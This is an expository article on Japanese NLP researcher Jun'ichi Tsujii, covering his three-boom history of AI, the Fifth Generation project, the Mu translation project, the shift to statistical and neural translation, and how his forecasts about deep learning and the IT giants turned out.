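# Jun'ichi Tsujii on the history of AI and its booms and busts

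## Tsujii's career and his three-boom history of AI

Jun'ichi Tsujii, born in 1949, is a Japanese computer scientist who works on natural language processing (NLP), the engineering of systems that process human language. In May 2015 he became the first director of the Artificial Intelligence Research Center (AIRC), which Japan's trade ministry had set up inside the national research institute AIST. He began research in the early 1970s, and later in his career he has often discussed the field's history in lectures, essays and talks. Like many writers in Japan, he divides that history into three AI booms. A boom is a period of rising funding and expectations, and an AI winter is the period of reduced funding and interest that follows.

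### From Kyoto to AIRC

Tsujii entered the master's course at Kyoto University in April 1971, according to the career summary he showed in *AI and the Future of the Economy and Society* (2015), a talk at a government-affiliated economics institute. He first joined the laboratory of Toshiyuki Sakai, whose group studied vision, speech and language. According to Nishida's *The Best of AI in Japan* (2012), the group presented the world's first face-recognition system at the 1970 Osaka Expo. In 1973 Tsujii became an assistant to Makoto Nagao, who was also part of that group, and in 1979 he became an associate professor. He wrote his doctorate on question answering and worked with Nagao on machine translation, including the Mu project of the 1980s. From June 1981 to April 1982 he was an invited researcher at France's CNRS in Grenoble.

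In November 1988 he left for a chair in Manchester, where he later ran the Centre for Computational Linguistics. He moved to the University of Tokyo in 1995, and from 2005 he also directed Britain's National Centre for Text Mining in Manchester. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main scholarly society of his field, gave him its Lifetime Achievement Award in 2021. In its notice, the ACL emphasised his tools for extracting facts from biomedical papers and Enju, a program that made a linguistic theory of grammar practical for analysing sentences.

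In April 2011, Tsujii joined Microsoft Research in Beijing, the move that seems to have most shaped his ideas about how AI research should work. Tsujii (2016), in *AIRC at AIST and AI Application in Patent Management*, wrote that belonging to both Tokyo and Microsoft had shown him a weakness of Japanese universities. Their laboratories suit a single group studying one subject in depth, but make it hard for specialists from different fields to work closely together. Microsoft had the specialists and the technology in one place, and he credited such concentrations with the rapid progress of the time. AIRC, which opened with 77 people, was his chance to build one in Japan.

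Tsujii's account of AI's history is spread across several kinds of text. His ACL award lecture is a researcher's memoir of language processing. His memorial essay on Nagao appeared in the journal of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence. Most of the rest comes from his years as a director and consists of columns, slides, and essays for the yearbook of Japio, Japan's patent information organisation, where in 2019 he described AIRC as a response to the third boom. In these directorial texts he gives little historical detail, usually covering the past in a page or two before arguing for what AIRC is doing.

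### Three booms on one slide

He set out the whole scheme as a single timeline in *AI Technology in Japan*, a slide deck on the website of NEDO, the state agency that funded much of AIRC's work. The deck is undated, but its latest item is a press release of 25 November 2021. A companion deck by his deputy, Murakawa (2022), *Research and Development of Human-Centred AI Technology Embedded in the Real World*, is dated 16 June 2022 and has a neighbouring file number, so the two men probably spoke at the same event. If so, Tsujii showed the timeline about five months before ChatGPT was released.

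Tsujii's timeline begins with a "dawn", followed by search and inference, then knowledge representation, then machine learning. He marks it with four events: the ENIAC computer in 1946, the 1956 Dartmouth meeting that gave AI its name, the medical program MYCIN in 1974, and Deep Blue's chess victory in 1997.

He says the first boom ended because its methods could not cope with real problems. A search program looks through possible sequences of steps for one that reaches a goal, and inference derives new statements from given ones. The historian Thomas Haigh explains in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, a column for Communications of the ACM, that outside a very small world the possible sequences multiply until the computer runs out of time and memory. Researchers therefore limited their programs to very small worlds. The best-known result, Terry Winograd's SHRDLU of 1971, could converse impressively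 about a table of toy blocks, but Winograd later conceded that even there it had never worked reliably.

Tsujii (2017) writes in *The Next Phase of Artificial Intelligence* that early AI researchers took up go, shogi and automatic theorem proving partly because these seemed to call for human intelligence. Another reason was that they could study these problems without help from people in other fields, such as doctors or factory engineers.

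In the second boom, researchers tried to put experts' knowledge, such as a doctor's, into machines. An expert system such as MYCIN stores this knowledge as a list of if-then rules, and a separate program applies them to a case. On the slide, Tsujii says only that the knowledge was hard to write down, but he explains why in his 2016 essay. Doctors had to write the rules by hand, which took a great deal of work. The rules had exceptions and became entangled, which made them hard to maintain. He considers the most serious problem to be that experienced doctors often agree on a diagnosis but explain differently how they reached it. He infers that much of their skill is tacit, gained from practice and never put into words, so interviewing them more carefully would not have recovered it. Engineers called the difficulty of capturing experts' knowledge the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck.

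Takao Terano, who built such systems for the electric power industry, describes a different weakness, which is that rules went out of date even when the expert had expressed the knowledge perfectly well. *Survey of Artificial Intelligence Research, Past, Present, and Future* (Terano, 2019) gives the example of a blast-furnace rule: if the molten metal at a certain point looks red, add coke. Once a better instrument reports temperature instead of colour, engineers have to rewrite that rule and every other rule of its kind. This explains why companies did not keep the systems they had built despite the difficulties Tsujii identified.

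In the third boom, the program itself finds regularities in large collections of data. Tsujii also puts an "era of big data" on the timeline. In *Aiming at Human-in-the-Loop AI* (2021), he distinguishes big-data analysis, which presented patterns for people to interpret and base decisions on, from machine learning, in which the program makes the decisions.

Terano divides the history of AI into the same three booms as Tsujii, and so does Mitsubishi Electric's house journal, 三菱電機技報 (2025), which adds a generative AI boom beginning in 2022.

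### Machines that think, machines that recognise

Tsujii also divides the history of AI in two, a scheme that is more his own than the three booms. He groups the older work as "AI from computationalism", after the view that thinking is a form of computation, and describes its aim as a machine that thinks. This category corresponds to what English-language writers call symbolic AI, in which a program reasons over explicit rules and facts that people write down. He describes the aim of machine learning and deep learning, which trains neural networks of many layers on large amounts of data, as a machine that recognises.

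A thinking machine in this sense can chain statements together and show the chain. A recognising machine can tell that a scan resembles earlier scans of diseased lungs, but it holds no statements about lungs that a doctor could inspect. For Tsujii, then, the third boom succeeded at recognition without advancing the first two booms' aim of building a thinking machine.

Tsujii had divided AI in a similar way since he took over AIRC, but the categories' contents changed. In his 2015 talk he described one stream that takes human beings as its model and another that grows out of data science, and he summed up the contrast by saying that machines think with data and humans with knowledge. He put deep learning in the human-modelled stream then, because it took hints from the brain, but the NEDO deck groups it with data. The change is reasonable, since by then deep learning's results depended far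 more on the size of the data than on any likeness to neurons. But it suggests that the division is a way of organizing the field for an argument rather than a finding about it.

Tsujii makes his argument on the deck's last slide, where he writes that "third-generation" AI handles specific tasks without understanding meaning or theory. A fourth generation, which he saw spreading among academics from about 2019, would combine induction from data with deduction from organised knowledge. AIRC had been pursuing "data-knowledge integration" since its founding. As its director, Tsujii had a motive to describe the past as data-based and knowledge-based approaches each failing on their own, though that does not make his history wrong.

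### The Fifth Generation project

The main national project of Japan's second boom was the Fifth Generation Computer project, which the government announced in 1981. Gaines, in *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing*, describes a plan to combine advances in chips, databases, AI and human-computer interaction in machines "closer to people", and recalls that the proposal came as a shock in the West. The American magazine Creative Computing (1984) told readers to expect computers that would converse in ordinary language, understand speech and pictures, and learn.

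The technical plan was narrower. According to Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, the trade ministry ran the project from 1982 to 1992, spent ¥54.15 billion (about $417 million) and employed around 100 young engineers. The work was done at a new institute, ICOT, by staff on loan from the computer manufacturers. ICOT chose logic programming, in which the programmer states facts and rules as logical formulas and the machine derives the answers. Different processors can follow different branches of a derivation at once, so ICOT designed hardware to run such programs, first sequential "inference machines" and then parallel ones.

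The machines worked, but few people outside the project wanted them. Boston Global Forum's *Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* (2025) gives the usual verdict that the project failed commercially but contributed a good deal to the theory of concurrent logic programming. Terano, who sat on an ICOT working group, writes that the project could hardly be called a success when it ended. His assessment is generous, given that magazines had described a computer that could talk and see.

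ICOT's director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, had offered a different measure early on. He told Creative Computing in 1984 that the purpose was to develop basic technology, and he distanced himself from the applications, better fishing yields among them, that the American expert-systems pioneer Edward Feigenbaum was predicting for it. Since Fuchi said this eight years before the end, his defenders are not simply moving the goalposts. But basic technology has to be taken up by somebody, and the computer industry went on without inference machines. Even the project's place in AI was open to dispute. In 1996 the journal of Japan's information processing society ran a feature on its results that included an article under the title *Did ICOT Conduct Research on AI?*

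Tsujii was in Kyoto for the first six years of the project and in Manchester for the rest. He does not name it on his timeline or in the yearbook essays of 2016, 2017 and 2021, and searches in Japanese and English found no discussion of it by him. The project would fit his account of the second boom, as a machine built for reasoning but given too little to reason about, though this interpretation is not his.

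### Whether the winters happened

Contrary to the standard story, Haigh argues that the "first AI winter" of the 1970s never took place. Prominent critics attacked AI from the late 1960s on, but the research community grew steadily. He counts seven AI textbooks published between 1971 and 1977. He also traces AI's place in the Association for Computing Machinery's model curricula, where it was an advanced elective in 1968 and required material for every computer science student in 1991.

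By his account, the real collapse came at the end of the 1980s and lasted two decades. Governments had inflated the bubble, largely out of fear of Japan's project. Feigenbaum campaigned on that fear in the United States, Britain launched its Alvey programme, and the American military research agency DARPA began a large AI initiative in 1983. Then expert systems disappointed their buyers. The computer maker DEC boasted that its systems saved more than $40 million a year, but by 1989 it needed 59 technical staff to maintain them, which few firms could afford. In a second column, *Between the Booms*, Haigh reports that attendance at AI conferences fell from a peak in 1986 to a low around 1999.

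It is uncertain how far this holds for Japan, and Haigh warns that his evidence is American and British. Terano remembers that AI was not a respectable subject in Japan in the mid-1970s. He and his friends read the latest papers together half in secret, like "hidden Christians", and told each other they would move to proper research by the age of thirty. But Nishida describes the major Japanese research groups as gaining ground in that decade. Both accounts can be right, since a few laboratories may have flourished while students elsewhere found no one willing to supervise them.

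Japanese sources also give a slightly different account of the end of the second boom. JIPDEC's *Survey Report on AI Technology and Market Trends* (1992), prepared under the trade ministry's guidance, reported that 7.5% of Japanese business sites had expert systems and that their users were highly satisfied. JIPDEC was an interested party, but these findings are hard to reconcile with a collapse already under way. A year later JIPDEC described a "paradigm shift" towards learning, neural computing and probabilistic methods. Terano dates the sudden end to the early 1990s and blames both the project's poor finish and the bursting of Japan's bubble economy, which wiped out corporate spending on advanced systems and had nothing to do with the difficulty of writing down knowledge.

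Tsujii's scheme still holds as a sequence of ideas after Haigh's revision, since Haigh also describes a shift from reasoning to knowledge and later to learning from data. It is less able to explain when funding rose and fell. If American AI was growing through the 1970s, the limits of search did not cause a winter there, and researchers moved to knowledge without a crash forcing them to. Tsujii's own dates also cast doubt on the link between ideas and funding. MYCIN, his emblem of the second boom, dates from 1974, in the middle of the supposed first winter. Deep Blue used search, the method of the first boom, to win in 1997, near the bottom of the slump that Haigh regards as real.

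The booms follow the popularity of the label "AI" more closely than they follow research. Yoichi Motomura, later a deputy director of AIRC, worked from 1993 to 2001 on Real World Computing, the ministry's next large project after the Fifth Generation. In the slides of *Consumer Digital Twins and AI That Co-evolves with People*, he notes that the second AI boom and the second neural-network boom were separate, but the third of each coincided. Haigh likewise finds that neural-network researchers kept working through the lean years under names such as pattern recognition and machine learning. IBM's speech group had been replacing linguists' rules with statistics since the 1970s without calling the work AI, and by about 1992, well into the AI winter, statistical methods had entered the mainstream of language processing, Tsujii's own field.

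## What Tsujii learned as translation moved from rules to neural networks

Tsujii built rule-based translation systems and then saw statistical and neural ones replace them. In *Natural Language Processing and Computational Linguistics*, the published form of his ACL award lecture, Tsujii (2021) applies that experience to the present. He thinks NLP, an engineering field, goes wrong when it loses touch with computational linguistics (CL), which he defines narrowly as the formal description of the rules languages follow. His example is the first generation of machine translation.

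### ALPAC and the first generation

In 1966 the US National Academy of Sciences' Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) reported that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and cost twice as much. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, writes that the report ended substantial American funding for about twenty years, and that people kept quiet about their interest in the subject for years afterwards. According to a letter printed in ALPAC (1966), the committee's chairman, John Pierce, prepared a separate statement of the support that computational linguistics needed, so the committee had not turned against language research as a whole. When translation research revived, it drew on computational linguistics.

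In the meantime, Tsujii recalls, nearly all academics left the field, except at a few institutes such as Kyoto and the GETA group in Grenoble. A handful of commercial systems survived. They replaced source-language expressions with target-language ones in no principled order, and their developers had been adding ad hoc programs for years. By the time Tsujii began working on machine translation in the late 1970s, these systems had become too convoluted to change or improve.

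### The Mu project

Kyoto responded with the Mu project, which Nagao led from 1982 to March 1986 with funding from Japan's Science and Technology Agency. According to *The Japanese Government Project for Machine Translation* (Nagao, Tsujii and Nakamura, 1985), the project was meant to show that computers could translate the abstracts of scientific and engineering papers between Japanese and English.

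Mu translated in three phases. Analysis finds the structure of the source sentence using only the rules of the source language. Transfer converts that structure into one that suits the target language, and is the only phase that needs knowledge of both languages. Generation then produces the translated sentence from the rules of the target language. Tsujii (1991), in *Machine Translation and Machine-Aided Translation*, illustrates the method with "Mr. Smith wrote a long letter". Analysis reduces "wrote" to the verb "write" plus a past tense, and identifies "a long letter" as its object. Transfer replaces "write" with *kaku* and "letter" with *tegami*, and moves the verb after its object, as Japanese requires. Generation inflects the verb to produce *Smith-san ga nagai tegami wo kaita*.

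The transfer phase borrowed an idea from computational linguistics. Linguists held that a finite set of rules generates infinitely many sentences, and that the meaning of a phrase comes from the meanings of its parts. Mu likewise built the translation of each phrase from the translations of the smaller phrases inside it. The dictionary entry for the phrase's main word specified how to combine them.

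Tsujii credits this design, which drew on linguistic theory, with helping the team deliver systems in both directions within four years. Tsujii (1987), in *The Current Stage of The Mu-Project*, reports that native speakers judged about 80% of the results understandable (the percent sign is missing from the printed text). But the English analysis grammar alone had well over two thousand rules, 1,159 of them for appositions and inserted phrases. Many rules existed only to handle very odd constructions, and he admitted that they made the systems "clumsy and difficult to maintain". In a footnote to the 2021 article, he calls this kind of analysis "clumsy and convoluted", almost the same words he uses for the first generation.

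The dictionaries had a problem also seen in the expert systems of the second AI boom. In *Future Directions of Machine Translation*, Tsujii (1986) reports that different people coded word meanings differently, even with detailed manuals. The team had sorted nouns into about 50 semantic categories, but most were less useful than expected for rejecting nonsensical readings.

Tsujii said in a conference talk in November 1990 that working systems had disproved ALPAC's scepticism about cost. The Pan American Health Organization reported saving 61% of the money and 45% of the staff time with its Spanish–English system. A Japanese company translating computer manuals raised its output per translator from about 125 to 165 pages a month, after spending a year and a half preparing glossaries. These figures came from satisfied users, and Tsujii acknowledged that many other firms had given up within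 months. All the successful systems relied on people to correct the output.

### Why meaning would not stay neutral

Many researchers at the time hoped to do without the transfer phase. They thought of analysis as moving from words through syntax to meaning, with languages becoming more alike at each level. The highest level was an interlingua, a representation of meaning that belongs to no particular language. A program could generate a sentence in any target language from the interlingua, so developers would not need a separate transfer component for every pair of languages. Tsujii argued in 1986 that this was a mistake, and still thought so in 2021.

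One of his reasons is that the climb loses information. "John opened the door with the key", "The key opened the door" and "The door opened" can describe the same event, and an influential linguistic theory gave all three the same underlying structure. But writers choose between them based on what they want to emphasise and what the reader already knows, and a good translation has to preserve that choice.

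He also showed that different languages require speakers to give different information. The English sentence "I'll come tomorrow" has five Japanese versions in Tsujii's paper, and the right one depends on whether the hearer ranks above the speaker, whether the two are close and whether the speaker is a man or a woman. Similarly, a single Japanese sentence can mean that someone met a nurse, the nurse, nurses or the nurses. Native speakers do not find their own sentence ambiguous, and notice that something is missing only when they translate it. Someone analysing only English would therefore not know what to record for a Japanese translator, and a list of everything any language might require would have no obvious end.

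This is a strong argument against a universal interlingua, though not against every shared representation. In *What is 'PIVOT'?*, Tsujii (1987) accepted that an interlingua could work very well in a narrow setting, such as telephone calls to book a hotel. For general text, he proposed that the transfer phase use every level of the source sentence together, from word order to meaning. Neural translation later came closer to this than to an interlingua in one respect, since the network can draw on any part of the source sentence as it produces each word. But it does so with learned numbers rather than the explicit linguistic levels he had in mind.

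The Japanese verb *asobu* posed a harder problem. Its core meaning is roughly to spend time without doing anything useful. Japanese speakers can use it where English speakers would say that children "play" in a park, a tourist "stays" in Paris or someone "spends" a year in Australia. The right English verb depends on the situation, and much of the evidence for it lies outside the phrase containing *asobu*. This conflicts with Mu's method of building translations up from small units.

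Rule-based programs can choose a translation by checking neighbouring words, and sometimes that is nearly enough. For "wear", Japanese has *kiru* for suits, *haku* for shoes and stockings, and *kaburu* for hats, so a program that classifies nouns can usually pick the right verb. But when a robber wears a stocking over his face, the correct verb is *kaburu*. A programmer could add a rule for robberies, but other exceptions would follow. Tsujii concluded that a translator has to reconstruct the scene and then describe it as a speaker of the other language would. Nobody in 1990 knew how to program that, and he ended his talk by declaring that computer programs alone could not translate.

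### Letting probabilities choose

Statistical translation did not solve this problem by reconstructing scenes. It estimated which translation was most likely. Tsujii (2023), in *ChatGPT Revolution*, explains it with the Japanese sentence for "people eat apples". The system considers several English words for each Japanese word, such as "people" or "boys" for *hitobito* and "eat" or "have" for *taberu*, and several orders in which to put them. It gives each candidate a score:

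score = probability of the word matches × probability of the English word sequence

It then chooses the candidate with the highest score. (A full system also multiplies in the probability of how the word positions correspond, which he leaves to a footnote.) "Eat people apples" scores low on the second factor because its word order is rare in English. "Boys eat apples" is good English but scores low on the first factor because *hitobito* seldom means boys.

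The system estimates these probabilities from large collections of text, so nobody has to write a rule that English verbs precede their objects. The same estimates capture some knowledge of the world. "People eat apples" is a more probable sequence than "apples eat people", so the system will choose it even without an explicit statement about who eats what. Tsujii describes neural translation as training a network to calculate the equivalent of these probabilities.

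His own work with probabilities was mostly in parsing, or working out a sentence's grammatical structure. In "I watched the girl on TV", grammar allows "on TV" to describe either the girl or the watching. Tsujii suggests in his 2021 article that meaning may mainly make some interpretations more plausible, rather than rule others out. If he is right, rules that only permit or forbid were a poor tool for disambiguation, the task of choosing the intended reading, and probabilities suited it much better.

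Enju, the parser his Tokyo group developed, combined the two. A statistical program first gives each word a likely grammatical label based on the words around it. A simplified grammar then removes sequences of labels that cannot form a sentence. The full grammar builds the structure and checks it, and if the check fails, the parser tries the next candidate. The probabilities came from treebanks, large collections of sentences whose structure people had marked by hand. Tsujii wanted to combine CL and statistics in this way, using a precise grammar from CL and statistics to make the choices. The work took years because the grammar, as linguists had written it, was far too slow to use.

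### What an average score hides

Treebanks also let researchers compare parsers numerically, usually by the share of links between words that a parser gets right. Tsujii considers this measure misleading because most links are trivial ones between neighbouring words. Errors are concentrated in the links that matter most to the meaning, such as which word a prepositional phrase modifies or which words or phrases an "and" joins.

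A parser can have a high average score and still make mistakes in most sentences. Suppose, in an example that is not Tsujii's own, that a sentence has 20 links and a parser gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that it gets the whole sentence right is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so it would make at least one mistake in almost two out of three such sentences.

Real errors are not independent. In *Descriptive and Empirical Approaches to Capturing Underlying Dependencies among Parsing Errors*, Hara, Miyao and Tsujii (2009) corrected Enju's errors one at a time and reran the parser to see which others disappeared. They describe how a single misinterpretation can produce several errors. If a parser takes "shelf" instead of "book" as the thing that was read in "the book on the shelf which I read yesterday", it gets the links of both "which" and "read" wrong. Errors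 therefore cluster in some sentences, while others have none.

Enju scored 90.69 in this study on a measure that combines the share of its links that were correct with the share of the correct links that it found. About 44% of the sentences were free of error, so Tsujii exaggerated when he later said that a fully correct sentence is "very rare". His broader point still holds, because Enju made at least one error in 1,009 of 1,811 sentences, more than half, despite scoring above 90. Misplaced prepositional phrases were the largest group among the errors that the team could classify.

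### What biologists taught him

Tsujii had begun his career with question answering, but came to feel that the target was ill defined, because knowledge of the world varies from person to person. Biomedicine gave him another chance at the problem, because biologists largely agree on what counts as knowledge in their field, had already organised much of it in databases, and needed help connecting findings scattered across thousands of papers. His teams in Tokyo and Manchester built GENIA, a collection of 2,000 abstracts in which they marked both the grammar and the facts that biologists considered important.

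Tsujii expected to rely mainly on grammar. The teams used Enju to find the structure of each sentence, and wrote patterns over these structures to extract events such as one protein acting on another. The patterns worked reasonably well at first but soon became clumsy and convoluted again. The teams did better when they treated grammar as one cue among many, and later when they used a language model in which linguistic information is at most implicit. Tsujii concedes that linguistic structure mattered less than he had expected. He thinks it matters more when a system must combine findings from several papers, because grammar helps show whether an author is asserting a claim or only speculating.

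The way biologists reasoned also surprised him. NLP researchers tended to think of reasoning as logic applied to symbols. But an expert who knew that one protein took part in a process would infer that a protein with a similar three-dimensional shape probably did too. Tsujii points out that authors rarely write such similarities down, so a language model trained on papers would miss them, and that the biologists' formal classifications are too coarse to capture them. He proposed adding other sources, such as databases of protein structures. This complicates his division of AI into machines that think and machines that recognise, because these experts reasoned by recognising similarities.

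### Is neural translation repeating the first generation?

At the end of the 2021 article, Tsujii calls neural networks a paradigm shift and expects a great deal from them, especially in combining language with images, sound and knowledge. But he fears they may meet difficulties like those of first-generation machine translation. Engineers could keep raising overall scores by adjusting their models while some serious errors remained, and without systematic analysis they would not recognise the technology's limits. He proposes reconnecting NLP and CL. Linguists would explain the errors, and would in turn have to broaden theories that tend to treat language as a closed system.

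The likeness holds for errors and how they are measured. In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) tested automatic metrics that score a translation by comparing it with a human reference. They replaced names in the reference with wrong ones, such as Vicente Siso with Pablo Picasso, and checked whether the scores fell. Even the best metric gave the translation a higher score against the falsified reference in 23% of cases, and a widely used older one did so in 98%. The test does not measure how often translation systems get names wrong, but a developer who relied on such scores could easily miss the mistake.

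*Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) offers more direct evidence, with 3,456 examples that most leading systems get wrong. In one, two nurses share the men's 100-metre world record, and the systems use a Czech word for female nurses, although the nurses must be men. Tsujii's *asobu* example concerns the same kind of mistake, in which the grammar is fine but the right word depends on the situation. For each example, contributors wrote rules that a correct translation must satisfy. On a difficult subset, the best of 29 models passed about 42% of the examples and human translations about 99%. The human figure is high by design, because the same contributors wrote the translations and the rules. But bilingual annotators also scored the human translations higher, at 81 points to 77 before they saw the rules and 91 to 68 afterwards. Six AI judges working without the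 rules all rated the model's translations higher. Many of the errors were therefore easy to miss until someone pointed them out.

The analogy does not extend to progress. First-generation systems stopped improving because engineers could no longer change one part without disrupting others. Training adjusts all of a neural network's parameters together, so engineers can improve it without understanding how each part works. Kim and colleagues looked at an annual evaluation in which experts mark the errors in each translation. The human reference came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, and in none of the three pairs in 2024. These results refute the 1990 forecast that programs alone could not translate, though they do not prove that machines beat the best translators, because references vary in quality. By 2025 Tsujii was himself testing how well language models translate.

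His own career also weakens the diagnosis. Mu's analysis grammar and the biomedical patterns were both based on linguistic theory, yet both grew convoluted. In each case the remedy was learning from data rather than better linguistic analysis. The first generation's trouble may have come less from a lack of theory than from trying to write everything by hand, as Mu also did.

The call to reconnect the two fields has held up better than the warning. Zouhar and colleagues had linguists study the examples to work out what makes a text hard to translate. When models were given the human-written rules before they translated, their average pass rate rose from 7% to 90%. Rules the models wrote themselves raised it only to 13%. Part of the gain is trivial, because a rule may give away the answer, for instance by stating that *babka* here means a pastry. But the models could usually translate correctly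 once told what to look out for. Mu's design came from linguists' theories, whereas the linguists' job here is to find out where a finished system fails.

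## What Tsujii expected of the deep-learning boom, and what happened

Tsujii ran AIRC while deep learning spread from image and speech recognition into the rest of AI. He wrote about the boom mainly to ask what Japan should do about it. In early 2016 he was worried, but by late 2017 he thought the boom was maturing and the giant IT companies were losing their dominance of the field.

### A noisy boom and a calm research world

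In January 2016, six months into the job, Tsujii wrote a column on "exit strategies" for research in the magazine of Japan's information processing society. He wrote that coming home from Beijing had felt stranger than coming home from Britain in 1995, because AI had changed so much in his four years away. His example of this change was a way of representing word meanings as lists of numbers. A researcher who had finished a doctorate in eastern Europe in 2012 published it a year later while at a giant IT company. Other groups took it up at once, and by 2014 the researcher had moved to another such company.

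Japan, by contrast, seemed strangely calm. There was plenty of talk about AI, but Tsujii found it superficial, and the research world carried on as if the talk did not concern it. At first he was struck by how young researchers avoided fixed-term posts and preferred universities to companies. He came to think this was not entirely their fault. Research in Japan lacked an "exit", a route out of the laboratory into products and careers, and the country had few of the giant IT companies that provided one elsewhere. He suggested that finding a different exit might be his centre's biggest task.

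Tsujii (2017) was blunter in *AIRC's Strategy and the Issues Surrounding AI*, a slide deck for the trade ministry. He complained that Japanese institutions waited for good applicants to turn up, held to old ideas of equal treatment and judged researchers by their papers. Meanwhile, companies abroad were bidding for the best people and hiring staff away from even American universities. AIST had recently become able to offer salaries of up to ¥50 million.

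### Why useful AI needs doctors and engineers

By 2017 Tsujii was describing the boom more hopefully. In AIST's brochure for the centre that year, he dismissed the earlier booms as "AI research for AI's sake" and said that AI was at last reaching society.

In his yearbook essay of the same year, Tsujii explains the difference. Early researchers mostly chose problems they could study alone, and when they did look outside their field, they turned to the sciences that study human beings, namely psychology, brain science and linguistics. Building a system to diagnose patients or run a production line requires other partners, such as doctors, engineers and financial specialists. They have the skills that the system must acquire, and their organisations often hold the data.

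The brochure's account fits the first boom well but the second badly, since the builders of expert systems did consult doctors and engineers. Tsujii's own later slides, *Real-world AI* (2019), also count against it, because they show the second boom as experts' knowledge flowing into the machine.

Tsujii called his programme AI "embedded in the real world". He meant that researchers should choose problems that somebody outside AI needed solved, and that their programs should be connected to the physical world, taking in data from sensors and acting through robots or vehicles.

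In one AIRC project, for example, the team put sensors on 41 wind turbines across Japan and trained a program on readings from normal operation so that it could flag abnormal ones. The brochure describes a case from 2015 in which the program raised an alarm in early July, when staff at the site had noticed nothing unusual. By mid-September the staff were discussing what to do about the turbine. The case shows why the researchers needed the operators, who had the turbines and could confirm the fault, though a single success doesn't show how often the program raised false alarms.

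The programme's other half was AI that cooperates with people. In his 2019 yearbook essay, Tsujii argues that machines are far better than humans at finding regularities in large amounts of data, while humans can learn from a few cases because they understand the mechanisms behind them. A doctor can therefore deal with a condition that hardly appears in any records. For the two to work together, the machine must be able to explain its conclusions.

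His slides use an evacuation drill at Tokyo's New National Theatre as an example of cooperation. In 2014 about 1,300 people left a concert during a simulated fire while researchers measured how the crowd moved. Based on the analysis, the organisers of a second drill in 2017 kept the doors open and steered people away from the front exits. The second evacuation involved 8% fewer people and took 35% less time. The improvement is large, although an audience at a second drill may also behave differently. The work relied on measuring and simulating crowds, so "AI" in Tsujii's programme covered much more than deep learning.

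### From excessive expectation to steady work

In the 2017 essay Tsujii describes the previous two years as a transition from excessive expectations to steadier research and development, as people found out what the technology could and could not do. Others in Japan were also confident. IPA's *AI White Paper 2017* (2017), from a government-affiliated agency for information technology, joked about third time lucky and predicted that AI would take root this time. In February 2019 Tsujii told an audience that the spread of AI was "still at its dawn". This is compatible with his 2017 view, since excitement can fade before most of the uses have arrived.

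He was also making the case for his own centre, and his view of where AI was going supported its need for money. The centre had grown from 77 people to 438 by September 2017, counting visitors, students and staff on loan, and reached 563 by January 2019. The ministry was putting ¥19.5 billion into new facilities where AIRC and its partners could collect data and test robots. A boom that depended on hospitals and factories suited a public laboratory in Japan, where both were strong. Tsujii argued in the brochure that only a public body could link data that companies would not open to one another. That is plausible for medical records, for which he cited the European Bioinformatics Institute as a model.

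### The forecast about the IT giants

In March 2017, at a meeting on the centre's state-funded projects, Tsujii presented a slide showing data, money and researchers concentrating in America's giant IT companies. These companies formed a closed system and bought up start-ups, while in Japan and Europe the needs, the technology and the data were scattered among different organisations. In his yearbook essay that autumn, he wrote that the giants' dominance was "fast breaking down".

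Tsujii based this on machine translation. Google already covered more than 100 languages, and each added language multiplied the pairs that needed a model. Practical use required still more models, because patents, hospital visits and hotel bookings differ in vocabulary and in the kinds of sentences used. Somebody would have to collect data and adapt a model for each purpose, which gave an opening to start-ups and to NICT, the national institute that led Japan's public research on translation. He expected the same in medicine, where hospitals and drug companies held the data.

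The same essay gives a reason for doubt, because Tsujii says that a good graduate student could write a neural translation model alone, but that finding its best settings meant training a huge number of versions and comparing them. Competing with Google and Microsoft therefore took computing power on their scale. NICT's researchers were using an AIST machine for this work.

Two years later, in the 2019 essay, Tsujii conceded that the concentration had become worse. AI research needs data, computing power and people who can devise algorithms, he writes, and each brought in the others. The companies' services collected data on their users, handling the data required enormous computing centres, and the profits paid for the researchers. He says this concentration had accelerated over the previous five years, so by his own later account the dominance was not breaking down in 2017, when he said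 it was.

He kept the forecast anyway. As AI spread to fields where other organisations held the data, he wrote, the giants would naturally lose their monopoly on data, and public computers would end their monopoly on computing power. His test case was BERT, a language model that Google had trained on 3.3 billion words and released in 2018. Other groups could adapt it to a task with fairly little data of their own, but few could afford to train such a model from scratch. AIST estimated that its new public computer, ABCI, could do it in under 20 minutes. In 2019 a public institute could still build a specialised model that beat a giant's general one. His colleagues used ABCI to train a version of BERT on 18 billion words of biomedical text, and it was much better than the original at picking out key terms in papers on cancer genetics.

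In 2023 Tsujii wrote that for the time being only giant IT companies could build systems like ChatGPT. They had to clean vast amounts of text, train the model and pay people to judge its answers, and OpenAI's team for this last task was about as large as the team that built the model. He noted that the companies were also closing off their data and methods, and that public bodies and some firms were working on open alternatives. By 2025 he described a race in which IT giants, states and specialised start-ups were all spending huge sums.

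Later developments in translation weakened the 2017 argument. In the 2025 essay, Tsujii reports that he often uses a general language model to translate and to correct his English, and he calls its skill at translation a by-product. He can adapt it to a situation by describing the situation in his request. A user who can do that has less need for separate models for the hotel and the hospital, and the need for many such models was supposed to let smaller competitors in.

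The outcome as of late 2026 is mixed. Artificial Analysis (November 2026), in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, ranked Google's new model third, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Neither company was an IT giant in 2017, so newcomers did break in. But they used enormous capital, some of it from the giants (Microsoft backed OpenAI), and built general models rather than the specialised ones Tsujii had in mind.

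Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and adapt, come closer to what he hoped for. CRDS, the strategy centre of the Japan Science and Technology Agency, already found in *New Trends in Artificial Intelligence Research 2025* (2025) that they were narrowing the gap with closed models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka put the best one, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best closed model on public sale. The best American one, from Amazon, was about six months behind. A hospital or small company that could not have trained a strong model can now adapt one to its own data.

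Specialised medical AI has also done well. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women. Radiologists using AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, against 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. This supports Tsujii's view that useful AI depends on doctors and their data. It is weaker evidence about market power, since a hospital can buy a specialised product while a few companies still control the general market.

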